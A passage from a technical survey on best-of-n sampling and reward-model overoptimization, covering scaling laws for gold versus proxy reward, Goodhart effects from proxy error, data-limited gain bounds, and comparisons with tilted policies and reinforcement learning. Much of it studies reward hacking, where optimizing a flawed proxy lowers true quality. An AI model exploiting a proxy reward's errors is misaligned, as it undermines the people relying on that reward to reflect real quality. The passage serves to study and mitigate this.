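The formula is simpler when written in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations produces a divergence of δ²/2 nats, so doubling the shift quadruples the divergence but doubles d.

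Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on their data, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for it. They then ran a better test. They had settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, before they collected any results at n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The curves fitted to the smaller values predicted the new results accurately. On the scale of d, though, this extends the range only from 2.4 to 3.2, and the published fits all come from one set of tasks. (They observed visually similar results with WebGPT.)

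They had less success finding a formula for the proxy reward. It rises almost in proportion to d, but curves slightly, and none of the formulas they tried predicted it well at larger n.

### Where the curve peaks

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2} \quad \text{and} \quad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

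(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, true reward peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-n reaches this with about 1,400 draws.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 79% |
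| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 92% |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 | 81% |

Four draws give more than half of the possible gain. The curve is so flat near its peak that going from 64 draws to 1,400 adds only 0.1 standard deviations. It is also symmetric in d about the peak, so best-of-64 gives the same gold reward as best-of-86,000. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. In this example, that divergence is 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion draws.

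### Larger proxies and more data

Both constants change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. β falls as the proxy grows, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a steady improvement in robustness. Because the divergence at the peak depends on the square of α/β, and n grows exponentially with divergence, a modest change in β can greatly change the best n. Halving β in the example above doubles the peak gain but moves the peak from 1,400 draws to about 200 billion. An experimenter who stopped at a few thousand draws would then see only the rise, and could wrongly conclude that the reward model was safe to optimize against indefinitely.

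Gao and colleagues also trained proxies of every size on different numbers of comparisons. More data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β didn't vary as regularly with the amount of data as with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes predicted preferences barely better than chance. The number of different comparisons mattered much more than the amount of training. A proxy that guessed at random would have a validation loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and going over them four times gave 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

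When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter reference policy with one of 6 billion, gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Best-of-n improved the gold reward by less, since the larger model's answers were better to begin with. They compared only these two policy sizes.

### Why gold reward rises with the square root of the divergence

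Suppose that the gold rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Then no policy at divergence K can gain more than σ√(2K), even with a perfect reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. It starts from a standard inequality of information theory, which for any t > 0 gives

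$$t \times \text{gain} \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;=\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2},$$

where R is now the gold reward of a single response and μ is its average under the reference policy. Dividing by t gives the bound K/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Quadrupling the divergence can therefore at most double the gain. With a perfect proxy, best-of-n comes close to this limit. The best of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a limit of 2.69, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, compared with a limit of 3.44.

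The limit depends on the shape of the reward distribution. In the earlier example of exponentially distributed scores, best-of-64 gained 3.7 standard deviations, well above the limit of 2.5 from the formula for normal rewards. We should therefore expect the early rise in proportion to √KL if gold rewards are roughly normal, but not for every reward distribution.

### What kind of error makes gold reward fall

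A real proxy reward is the gold reward plus some error. If both are normal, average zero and are independent of each other, with variances σ² and τ², then a response with proxy reward c has an average gold reward of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,c.$$

With equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is real and the other half is luck. Gao and colleagues call this *regressional Goodhart*. It lowers the slope of the gold curve, which they connect with α, but never makes the curve turn down.

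Whether gold reward falls as n grows depends on the average gold reward at each quantile of the proxy reward. Raising n shifts the selected response toward higher quantiles. If responses with higher proxy scores are always at least as good on average, this shift can't lower the expected gold reward. Gold reward can fall only if the very highest-ranked responses are worse on average than some ranked below them.

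This can happen even when the error is independent of the gold reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the gold reward, the average gold reward of the remaining responses eventually returns to that of the reference policy, because extremely high scores are almost always due to extreme errors and give almost no information about quality. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward grows without bound.

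Their theorems cover threshold policies and policies trained with a KL penalty, not best-of-n, but the threshold results also apply to it when no two responses tie. Given the runner-up's score in a batch, the winner is a random draw from all responses that would beat that score. Best-of-n is therefore a threshold policy whose threshold is the runner-up's score, which rises with n.

Error that is independent of quality can't push gold reward below the reference policy's level. With such error, a good response is at least as likely as a bad one to clear any score threshold, so the responses that clear it are at least as good as average. Gold reward can fall below the reference policy's level only if the error is larger on bad responses than on good ones.

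The next table compares three kinds of proxy error when gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. In the first case, every proxy score includes an independent normal error of the same size. In the other two, the proxy is correct except on one response in a thousand, where it adds an enormous and highly variable bonus. If a batch contains any of these responses, best-of-n picks the one with the largest bonus.

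| n | Normal error on every response | Rare, huge errors on responses of average quality | Rare, huge errors on responses one standard deviation below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

At n = 100, the proxies with rare errors look better than the one with ordinary noise, but at n = 10,000 the true reward from using them has fallen back to its n = 1 level or below it.

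Gao and colleagues think the decline in their experiments comes mainly from *extremal Goodhart*, meaning the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data, which they associate with the coefficient β in their formula. The formula has no lower limit, so if it continued to hold at larger divergences, gold reward would eventually fall below its starting level, which heavy-tailed error alone can't explain.

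Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores on the chat model's text looked approximately normal, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would put a policy 13 nats from the chat model, while raising the average proxy reward by only about 0.02 points. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality. The declines seen so far are therefore more likely to come from errors that worsen on unusual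 responses. Heavy tails could still matter for future reward models, for example if the reward were an amount of money.

### How much gain the training data can support

The 2022 formula has no term for the number of comparisons behind the proxy. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law that does. If K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

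$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

Their theory imagines a large universe of possible responses with independent, normally distributed gold rewards. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so even an ideal policy can do no better than to pick the best of those 2pM. The average best of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Combining this with the limit on any policy at divergence K gives

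$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound is nearly attainable. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. Choosing the top-ranked suitable response achieves a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when the divergence allows it. Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so for large M this gain differs from the bound by a factor of at most about √2. A similar result holds when the labels are noisy.

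In this model, a divergence much above log(pM) is wasted. Ten times as many comparisons raise log(pM) by 2.3 nats, and ten times as many draws raise the divergence of best-of-n by the same amount. The upper bound therefore suggests that the useful n grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. With the construction that compares every pair, the useful n grows only with the square root of that number.

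The theory explains why gold reward should rise and then level off, but not why it should fall. The proxy in the construction is better calibrated than real reward models because it equals each response's expected gold reward given the data, so optimizing it further leaves gold reward unchanged.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192. They fitted a straight line relating this peak to √log M across ten values of M, and repeated the test with the *tilted policy*, which reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the proxy reward. The table gives R², the share of the variation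 in peak reward that the line accounts for.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones. The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract covers only the exact labels.

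These results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a line in √M has an R² of 0.803, and a line in M has 0.571. But a line in log M fits the same data with an R² of 0.990, and with noisy labels it fits slightly better than √log M for both best-of-n and the tilted policy. Statistical tests found no significant difference between log M and √log M for the smallest proxy in any condition. With exact labels, the tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies.

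Log M and the square root of log M are hard to tell apart over this range. As M grows from 600 to 300,000, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root plotted against it is nearly a straight line. The safe conclusion is that the peak rises very slowly with data, at about the rate of log M or its square root.

Every training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The benefit of a larger dataset may therefore come partly from the variety of prompts and not only from the number of comparisons. The law fit even though the gold rewards weren't normally distributed, which counts in its favor. On the four prompts that the researchers examined, every distribution had a longer tail on the low side.

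For best-of-n, the divergence axis uses log n − (n−1)/n, which is an upper bound on the actual divergence. This doesn't affect the R² values, because they relate peak reward to M alone. For the same reason, they don't test the other half of the law, the limit set by K. Any error in the axis would also affect a KL budget chosen using the law.

### Is best-of-n a good method at the best n?

If gold reward falls at large n, an experimenter can choose a smaller n. Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any other method.

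Huang and colleagues measure *regret*, the amount by which a method's average gold reward falls short of a target policy's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, they show that the regret of best-of-n is at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where C is the target's coverage by the reference policy and ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples. The C/n term is the cost of drawing too few responses to find a good one. The ε√n term is the cost of selecting for the proxy's mistakes. It can be this large because a proxy that overrates one response in n by ε√n still has a root-mean-square error of only ε, and best-of-n will return one of those responses about 63% of the time if they rank highest.

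For example, let C = 10 and ε = 0.01. At n = 30, the two terms are 0.33 and 0.05. At n = 100, both are 0.1, and at n = 1,000, they are 0.01 and 0.32. The best choice is around n = 100, with a regret of about 0.2, but the best guarantee any method can offer is about ε√C, or 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the regret of best-of-n can shrink only as ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves, while the best possible regret shrinks in proportion to ε.

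They attribute this to n controlling both how widely the method searches and how strongly it relies on the proxy, since the right value for one may be wrong for the other. Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, separates the two. It ignores responses whose proxy reward is below a cutoff and accepts the others with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. A separate parameter limits how much likelier any response can become, however many samples the method draws. The method achieves the best possible guarantee, which doesn't get worse as n grows. In tests on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method levelled off.

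In March 2026, Sriraman and Block challenged the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal. They measure success by win rate and the proxy's error by ε_pw, the probability that the proxy and the gold reward rank two ordinary responses differently. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by these measures, up to a logarithmic factor.

The proof works because best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely, so the winner's win rate under the gold reward differs from its win rate under the proxy by at most n·ε_pw. If the proxy gets one pair in a thousand wrong, best-of-64 loses at most 6.4 percentage points this way. At n = 1,000 the bound is 100 points, which no longer limits the loss.

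The two results are compatible because they concern different goals, average reward and win rate. A few responses with very large errors can ruin an average reward, but each comparison in a win rate counts for at most one, no matter how bad the losing response is. Win rate is a natural measure for a chatbot that people judge by comparing answers. It is a poor measure for a system in which one terrible response does more harm than many good ones can make up for, because it doesn't reflect how bad that response is. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find best-of-n optimal if n is well chosen.

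Huang and colleagues report several cases in which their method reached a higher gold reward than best-of-n. But Sriraman and Block read the same experiments as mostly favoring best-of-n with the best choice of n, because it either reached a higher reward or needed fewer samples.

Both sides agree that best-of-n fails if n is too large. Sriraman and Block offer a simple fix: draw N responses, rank them by proxy reward, and return a random one from the top N/M. With M = 64 and N = 6,400, the method picks at random from the top 100. This approximates a 1/64-quantilizer, and drawing more samples only makes the approximation more accurate. Someone still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain more common where protection against a large n isn't needed.

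### Choosing n in practice

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive an equation for the best n. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of responses at proxy quantile u. The gold reward of best-of-n is the average of g under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

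The factor 1 + n log u is positive only for quantiles above e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n of responses, so raising n slightly shifts probability to those responses from the rest. At n = 100, drawing more responses helps only if the top 1% are better, on a suitably weighted average, than the responses they would replace. The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation using a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores.

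The method depends on a theorem that the gold reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem holds if g itself turns at most once, but Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, which is too broad. For example, if the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others, the average gold reward of best-of-n is 0.40 at n = 1, rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50, and climbs to 0.99 at n = 5,000. Averaging over many prompts may smooth out such irregularities, but on a single prompt the equation can have several solutions, and some of them could be minimums.

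Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune with 44-million-parameter proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where gold reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found an n near the peak. In some cases the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and the best policy was the reference policy. They also ran a simulation in which the proxy ranked the top 5% of responses in reverse order. From around n = 50 onward, soft best-of-n with well-tuned randomness achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n.

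This kind of calibration requires gold scores for at least a sample of prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid needing them by adapting the method to the distribution of each prompt's proxy scores. Their method selects aggressively, much like soft best-of-n, when high scores are rare, and more cautiously, like inference-time pessimism, when many responses score close to the maximum. They call the second case "heavy-tailed", meaning that rewards crowd near their upper limit, which is different from how Kwa and colleagues use the term.

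In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 draws, best-of-n often lost accuracy at large n. The adaptive method mostly avoided this decline and was more accurate than the purely pessimistic method. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws. The method also can't detect where the proxy is wrong from proxy scores alone. Two reward models could produce identical distributions of scores on a prompt even if one ranked the responses perfectly and the other ranked the worst ones highest, and the method would treat them the same way.

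## How close best-of-n comes to the best policy at the same divergence

For a given reward and KL divergence, one policy achieves a higher average reward than any other. Best-of-n is rarely that policy, but it often comes close. Best-of-4 wins 80.0% of comparisons with the reference policy, and no policy at the same divergence can win more than about 80.4%. The gap in average reward depends on the reward distribution and can be much larger.

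### The tilted policy

The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big].$$

This is the tilted policy. At λ = 0 it equals the reference policy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards. The tilted policy with λ = 1/β is also the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weighted by β.

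The proof that it is the best takes two steps. For any policy π, substituting the definition of π_λ into the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \log Z.$$

If π is the tilted policy itself, the left side is zero. Subtracting that case from the general one, for a policy π at the same divergence from the reference policy, leaves

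$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The right side is positive unless the two policies are identical, so every other policy earns less. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves this and also shows that a policy that earns almost as much reward as the tilted policy must be close to it in KL divergence, although the same gap in reward allows a larger divergence when λ is large.

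### The highest possible win rate

If no two responses tie, a policy's win rate is the average reward quantile u of its responses, because u is the probability of beating a fresh draw from the reference policy. Maximizing the win rate therefore means tilting by u instead of by the reward. Gui and colleagues show that the best density is proportional to e^(λu), with win rate and divergence

$$W = \frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda}} - \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \lambda W - \log\frac{e^\lambda - 1}{\lambda}.$$

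Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.636 nats. The tilted policy has the same divergence at λ ≈ 4.9, where W is 80.4%. The table also includes threshold sampling, which redraws until a response is in a chosen top fraction.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible | Threshold sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
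| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% | 92.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.46% | 98.46% | 97.9% |

Gui and colleagues find that the gap is largest at n = 2, at just under one percentage point. For large n it shrinks like 1/(2n³), because near the top of the ranking uⁿ⁻¹ is almost the same curve as e^(−(n−1)(1−u)), which is an exponential tilt. The matching λ is about n + 1.

The two policies differ most at the extremes. Best-of-4 makes the very best responses 4 times as likely and almost never returns the very worst. The tilted policy makes the best ones 5 times as likely, which no selection from four draws could do, and keeps the worst at 4% of their original probability. In their abstract, Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as essentially the policy that reinforcement learning from human feedback would learn from a reward that replaces each score with its quantile.

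### When best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of the time

The win rates in the third column are n/(n+1). The n samples and the opponent's response are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the opponent wins with probability 1/(n+1).

Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is an upper bound for any reference policy. Ties can only lower the win rate. If the opponent shares the top score with k members of the batch, the definition of win rate counts this as half a win, whereas breaking the tie at random among all k + 1 responses would give the batch a win with probability k/(k+1). The two agree when k = 1, so only ties among three or more responses lower the win rate. For n of 2 or more, best-of-n reaches the bound only if ties have probability zero.

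If no two responses have the same reward, the win rate falls short of its formula by at most (n−1)/2 times the probability that two draws are the same response. If that probability is one in a million, the shortfall for best-of-1,000 is at most 0.05 percentage points, while the comparable bound on the error in the KL formula is 2.0 nats. The win-rate formula is therefore safe to use at larger n than the KL formula. It eventually fails too, because the win rate can't exceed 1 − ε∞/2, where ε∞ is the probability of the best response under the reference policy.

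Beirami and colleagues conjecture that repeated responses never make the trade-off better than the curve for continuous rewards. The yes/no question fits the conjecture. Best-of-n approaches a 75% win rate on that question only as the divergence approaches 0.69 nats, while with continuous rewards best-of-3 wins 75% of the time at 0.43 nats.

### Similar win rates from different policies

Two policies can have almost the same win rate and divergence while returning noticeably different responses. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with their three-response example. The responses, from worst to best, have quantiles of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95, counting ties as half. (The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which conflicts with its own definition.) The last column shows the result of tilting by these quantiles until the divergence matches that of best-of-4, 0.45 nats.

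| | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response | 30% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Middle response | 60% | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Best response | 10% | 34.4% | 40.8% |
| Win rate | 50% | 71.7% | 72.4% |

Best-of-4's win rate is less than one point lower than the tilted policy's, but the tilted policy returns the worst response five times as often. If that response were harmful, best-of-4 would be the better choice.

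Threshold sampling does worse than both best-of-n and the best policy. Rejecting only the worst response wins 65.0% of the time at a divergence of 0.36 nats, while best-of-3 wins 68.3% of the time at 0.32 nats.

The weakness of threshold sampling is that it raises the probability of every passing response by the same factor, whether the response barely passes or is the best of all. If a fraction w passes, the divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. For large n, threshold sampling loses about 36% more comparisons than best-of-n at the same divergence.

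It makes better use of computation, though. With w = 1/4, it needs four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4. Its divergence is higher, at 1.39 nats, where the best possible win rate is 90.8%. Beirami and colleagues leave open how to design a method that best trades off reward, divergence and computation.

### Average reward is a different target

Win rate depends only on ranks, while average reward also depends on the distances between scores. The next table gives the gain in average reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, for four distributions of reward. Each "best possible" figure is the gain of the tilted policy with the same divergence as best-of-n.

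| Distribution of rewards | Best-of-4 | Best possible | Best-of-64 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential below a ceiling | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Uniform | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Normal | 1.03 | 1.13 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| Exponential with a long tail of high scores | 1.08 | 1.59 | 3.74 | 4.96 |

In the last row, best-of-64 achieves only three quarters of the possible gain. The tilted policy's likelihood ratio grows without limit as the score rises, but best-of-64 can't make any response more than 64 times as likely.

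The exact match in the first row follows from a theorem in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. If no two responses tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(r) is the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher. The tilted policy multiplies it by a constant times e^(λr). The two can agree for every response only if

$$F(r) = e^{\lambda (r-b)/(n-1)} \quad \text{for } r \le b.$$

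The rewards then have a ceiling b, and their distances below it follow an exponential distribution. The same distribution works for every n, with λ growing in proportion to n − 1. There is no particular reason to expect real reward models to produce this distribution. The match is not exact for a finite set of responses, but the error can be tiny. With 100 equally likely responses, the same reward function and n = 10, the two policies are about 0.000016 nats apart.

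*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) includes an example with a much larger gap. A model has three possible responses with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.42 nats and an average reward of 0.24, while the tilted policy averages 0.32 at the same divergence. Much of best-of-4's divergence comes from replacing the worst response with the middle one, which is hardly better. Best-of-4 can return the best response only if one of the four draws produces it, which happens 18.5% of the time, while the tilted policy returns it 34% of the time. In this example, best-of-n stays well below the optimal curve until n is around 50.

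The order is reversed on win rate: best-of-4 wins 72.3% of comparisons with the reference policy, and the policy tilted by reward wins 67.1%. Whether best-of-n is "nearly optimal" therefore depends on the measure. Sriraman and Block prove that inference-time pessimism, which Huang and colleagues designed for average reward, can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than picking at random from the top-ranked draws.

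The tilt strength λ that corresponds to a given n also depends on the scale used for rewards. On quantiles, λ is about n + 1. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximation for raw rewards in which λ grows roughly as √(2 log n) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With the paper's correction term, increasing n from 64 to 4,096 raises the λ for raw rewards by about 60%, while the λ for quantiles becomes 63 times as large.

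### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n has only one setting, n. Soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), adds λ as a second. The probability that it returns a particular response y is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\frac{1}{n}\big(e^{\lambda r(y)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} e^{\lambda r(y_j)}\big)}\right],$$

where the y_j are the other draws. As n grows with λ fixed, the average in the denominator settles at Z, and the whole expression becomes the tilted policy.

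For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. Soft best-of-n's average reward falls short of the tilted policy's by a fraction that also shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The 1/n rate for the divergence can't be improved in general, but the factor sinh²(λ/2) grows roughly as e^λ, so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats takes about 27 draws at λ = 1 and about 550,000 at λ = 10.

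Soft best-of-n is most useful when the goal is average reward and ordinary best-of-n is far from the optimum. It adds little on win rate, because the policy with the highest win rate diverges from ordinary best-of-4 by only 0.04 nats. A sharper form of the same theorem guarantees equal closeness for soft best-of-n only with about 40 or more draws.

### Convergence for very long outputs

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the tilted policy become similar for long outputs, whatever the fixed scores of the individual tokens. They assume that a model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is the sum of the tokens' scores. If n = e^(mδ) and the tilted policy has a divergence of mδ nats, then

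$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{1}{m}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_\lambda\big) = 0.$$

Under these assumptions, an output's reward depends only on the proportion of each token in it. The probability of drawing an output with given proportions is about e^(−mD), where D is their divergence in nats from the model's own token distribution. With e^(mδ) draws, best-of-n is therefore likely to find proportions up to δ nats away, but not much further. The best proportions within that range are those of the tilted policy, so best-of-n and the tilted policy earn the same reward per token in the limit. The earlier relationship between reward and divergence then implies that the policies themselves are close.

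*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* later extended the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens. A language model with a limited context window meets this condition, but the result is asymptotic and applies to outputs much longer than the window, while most answers fit inside it. The theorem also still requires the reward to be a sum of local scores, whereas reward models usually score a response as a whole.

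The number of draws is the larger obstacle. At 0.1 nats per token, an output of 100 tokens requires about 22,000 draws, and one of 1,000 tokens requires about 10⁴³. The theorem gives little information at an ordinary n. Best-of-64 on a 1,000-token answer moves at most 0.003 nats per token from the reference policy, so a small difference per token between best-of-n and the best policy is no evidence that they match closely. The total divergence between them can even keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the length.

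The average score per token of a long output is rarely far from its expected value, so best-of-n needs many draws to raise it much. Suppose each of 1,000 independent tokens scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Raising the average from 0.5 to 0.6 by selecting among whole outputs takes billions of draws. Choosing the better of two candidates at every token raises the average to 0.75, but it requires a score for every token and produces a policy with a KL divergence of 131 nats from the original.

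Mroueh offers a bound on the divergence between the two policies that holds at any n, but it can be extremely loose. With quantiles as the reward and n = 4, the bound is more than 300,000 nats, while the true divergence is about 0.4. (The tilted policy in this comparison has a divergence of log n, so it is further from the reference policy than best-of-4 is.)

Numerical tests are better evidence for moderate n. Yang and colleagues generated random models with more than 1,000 possible outcomes and found that best-of-n was never more than 0.01 nats from the tilted policy for n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, the difference stayed below 0.5 nats. But the rewards in these tests were logarithms of random probabilities, which are often generated by rescaling uniform random numbers to add up to 1. Logarithms of probabilities generated this way have almost exactly the distribution for which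 the two policies are identical, so a test that used them would favor agreement.

### The best policy for the proxy reward

All of these results concern the reward used for selection, which in practice is the proxy. Best-of-64 wins 98.5% of the time under the proxy, but with WebGPT it won only 68% of the time when people judged the answers. Some of that difference arises because people wouldn't all choose the same answer even if the reward model were excellent. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also stresses that how well best-of-n works depends critically on the quality of the proxy.

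If the proxy's highest scores are wrong, falling short of the optimum can be an advantage. Suppose proxy scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high scores, and the top one in a thousand responses get their scores through a flaw. At 3.17 nats, the policy with the highest average proxy reward returns a flawed response 31% of the time, while best-of-64 does so 6.2% of the time. The policy with the highest proxy win rate at that divergence does so 6.3% of the time, close to best-of-64, because neither policy depends on how far the flawed responses' scores exceed the rest.

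## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared at equal divergence

Best-of-n has generally improved responses more than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, though the two methods have produced responses of roughly equal quality at the same proxy reward. OpenAI researchers reported both findings in 2020 and measured them in detail in 2022. Reinforcement learning seems to move further from the reference policy for the same useful change, so a nat of divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods.

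### The first comparisons

The earliest comparison is in an appendix to the summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues. They increased optimization by raising n in best-of-n and by lowering the KL penalty in PPO. When both methods reached the same average proxy reward, labelers rated the summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. The paper reports this result without data, so the size of the gap is unknown.

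A year later, best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning in OpenAI's experiments with WebGPT. Best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers, while the version trained with reinforcement learning won only 58%. Applying best-of-n to the trained version was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

This practical comparison didn't hold divergence equal. Best-of-64 also used 64 times as much sampling, and OpenAI suggests that it won partly because it "got to browse many more websites". The reward model may also have favored best-of-64, because it was trained mostly on answers from models that hadn't been through reinforcement learning.

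### The scaling law for reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same proxy reward models. For best-of-n, gold reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For PPO without a KL penalty, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different values of α and β. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

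$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = e^{2\alpha/\beta - 2}, \qquad R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

With reinforcement learning, the gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times what it was when the gain peaked. For best-of-n, the factor is 4.

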